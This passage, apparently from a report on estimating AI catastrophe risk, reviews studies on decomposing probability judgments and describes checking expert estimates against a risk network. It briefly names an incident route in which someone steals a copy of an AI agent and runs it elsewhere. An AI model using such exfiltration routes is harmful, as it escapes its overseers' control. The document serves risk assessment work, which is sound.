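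Experiments give some support to breaking questions down. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that multiplying separate estimates improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six other problems. Its own experiments, with 280 people and 1,078 estimates, again found a benefit for extreme and uncertain values. The probability of an AI catastrophe may well be both extreme and uncertain. But the studies could measure accuracy only because their problems had known answers, and people may split a familiar quantity into sensible parts more easily than an unprecedented accident.

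*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from the students' conditional estimates were more reliable and more accurate than their direct estimates. Part of the benefit came from making estimates less extreme, which helps when people are overconfident. Making them less extreme could also make them less accurate if the true probability is very small, as it may be for a catastrophe.

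A company also can't use a broad estimate to decide whether to hire more staff or correct its configurations. But getting one takes little effort, so the modeller can ask experts for it before showing them the network. If an expert says 0.02 and the corrected network gives 0.0093, the gap is not surprising, because four small corrections had already raised the network's result by almost as large a factor. If the expert says 0.2, the modeller should ask how the expert imagines the incident happening. The expert may describe a route that the network lacks, such as someone stealing a copy of the agent and running it elsewhere.
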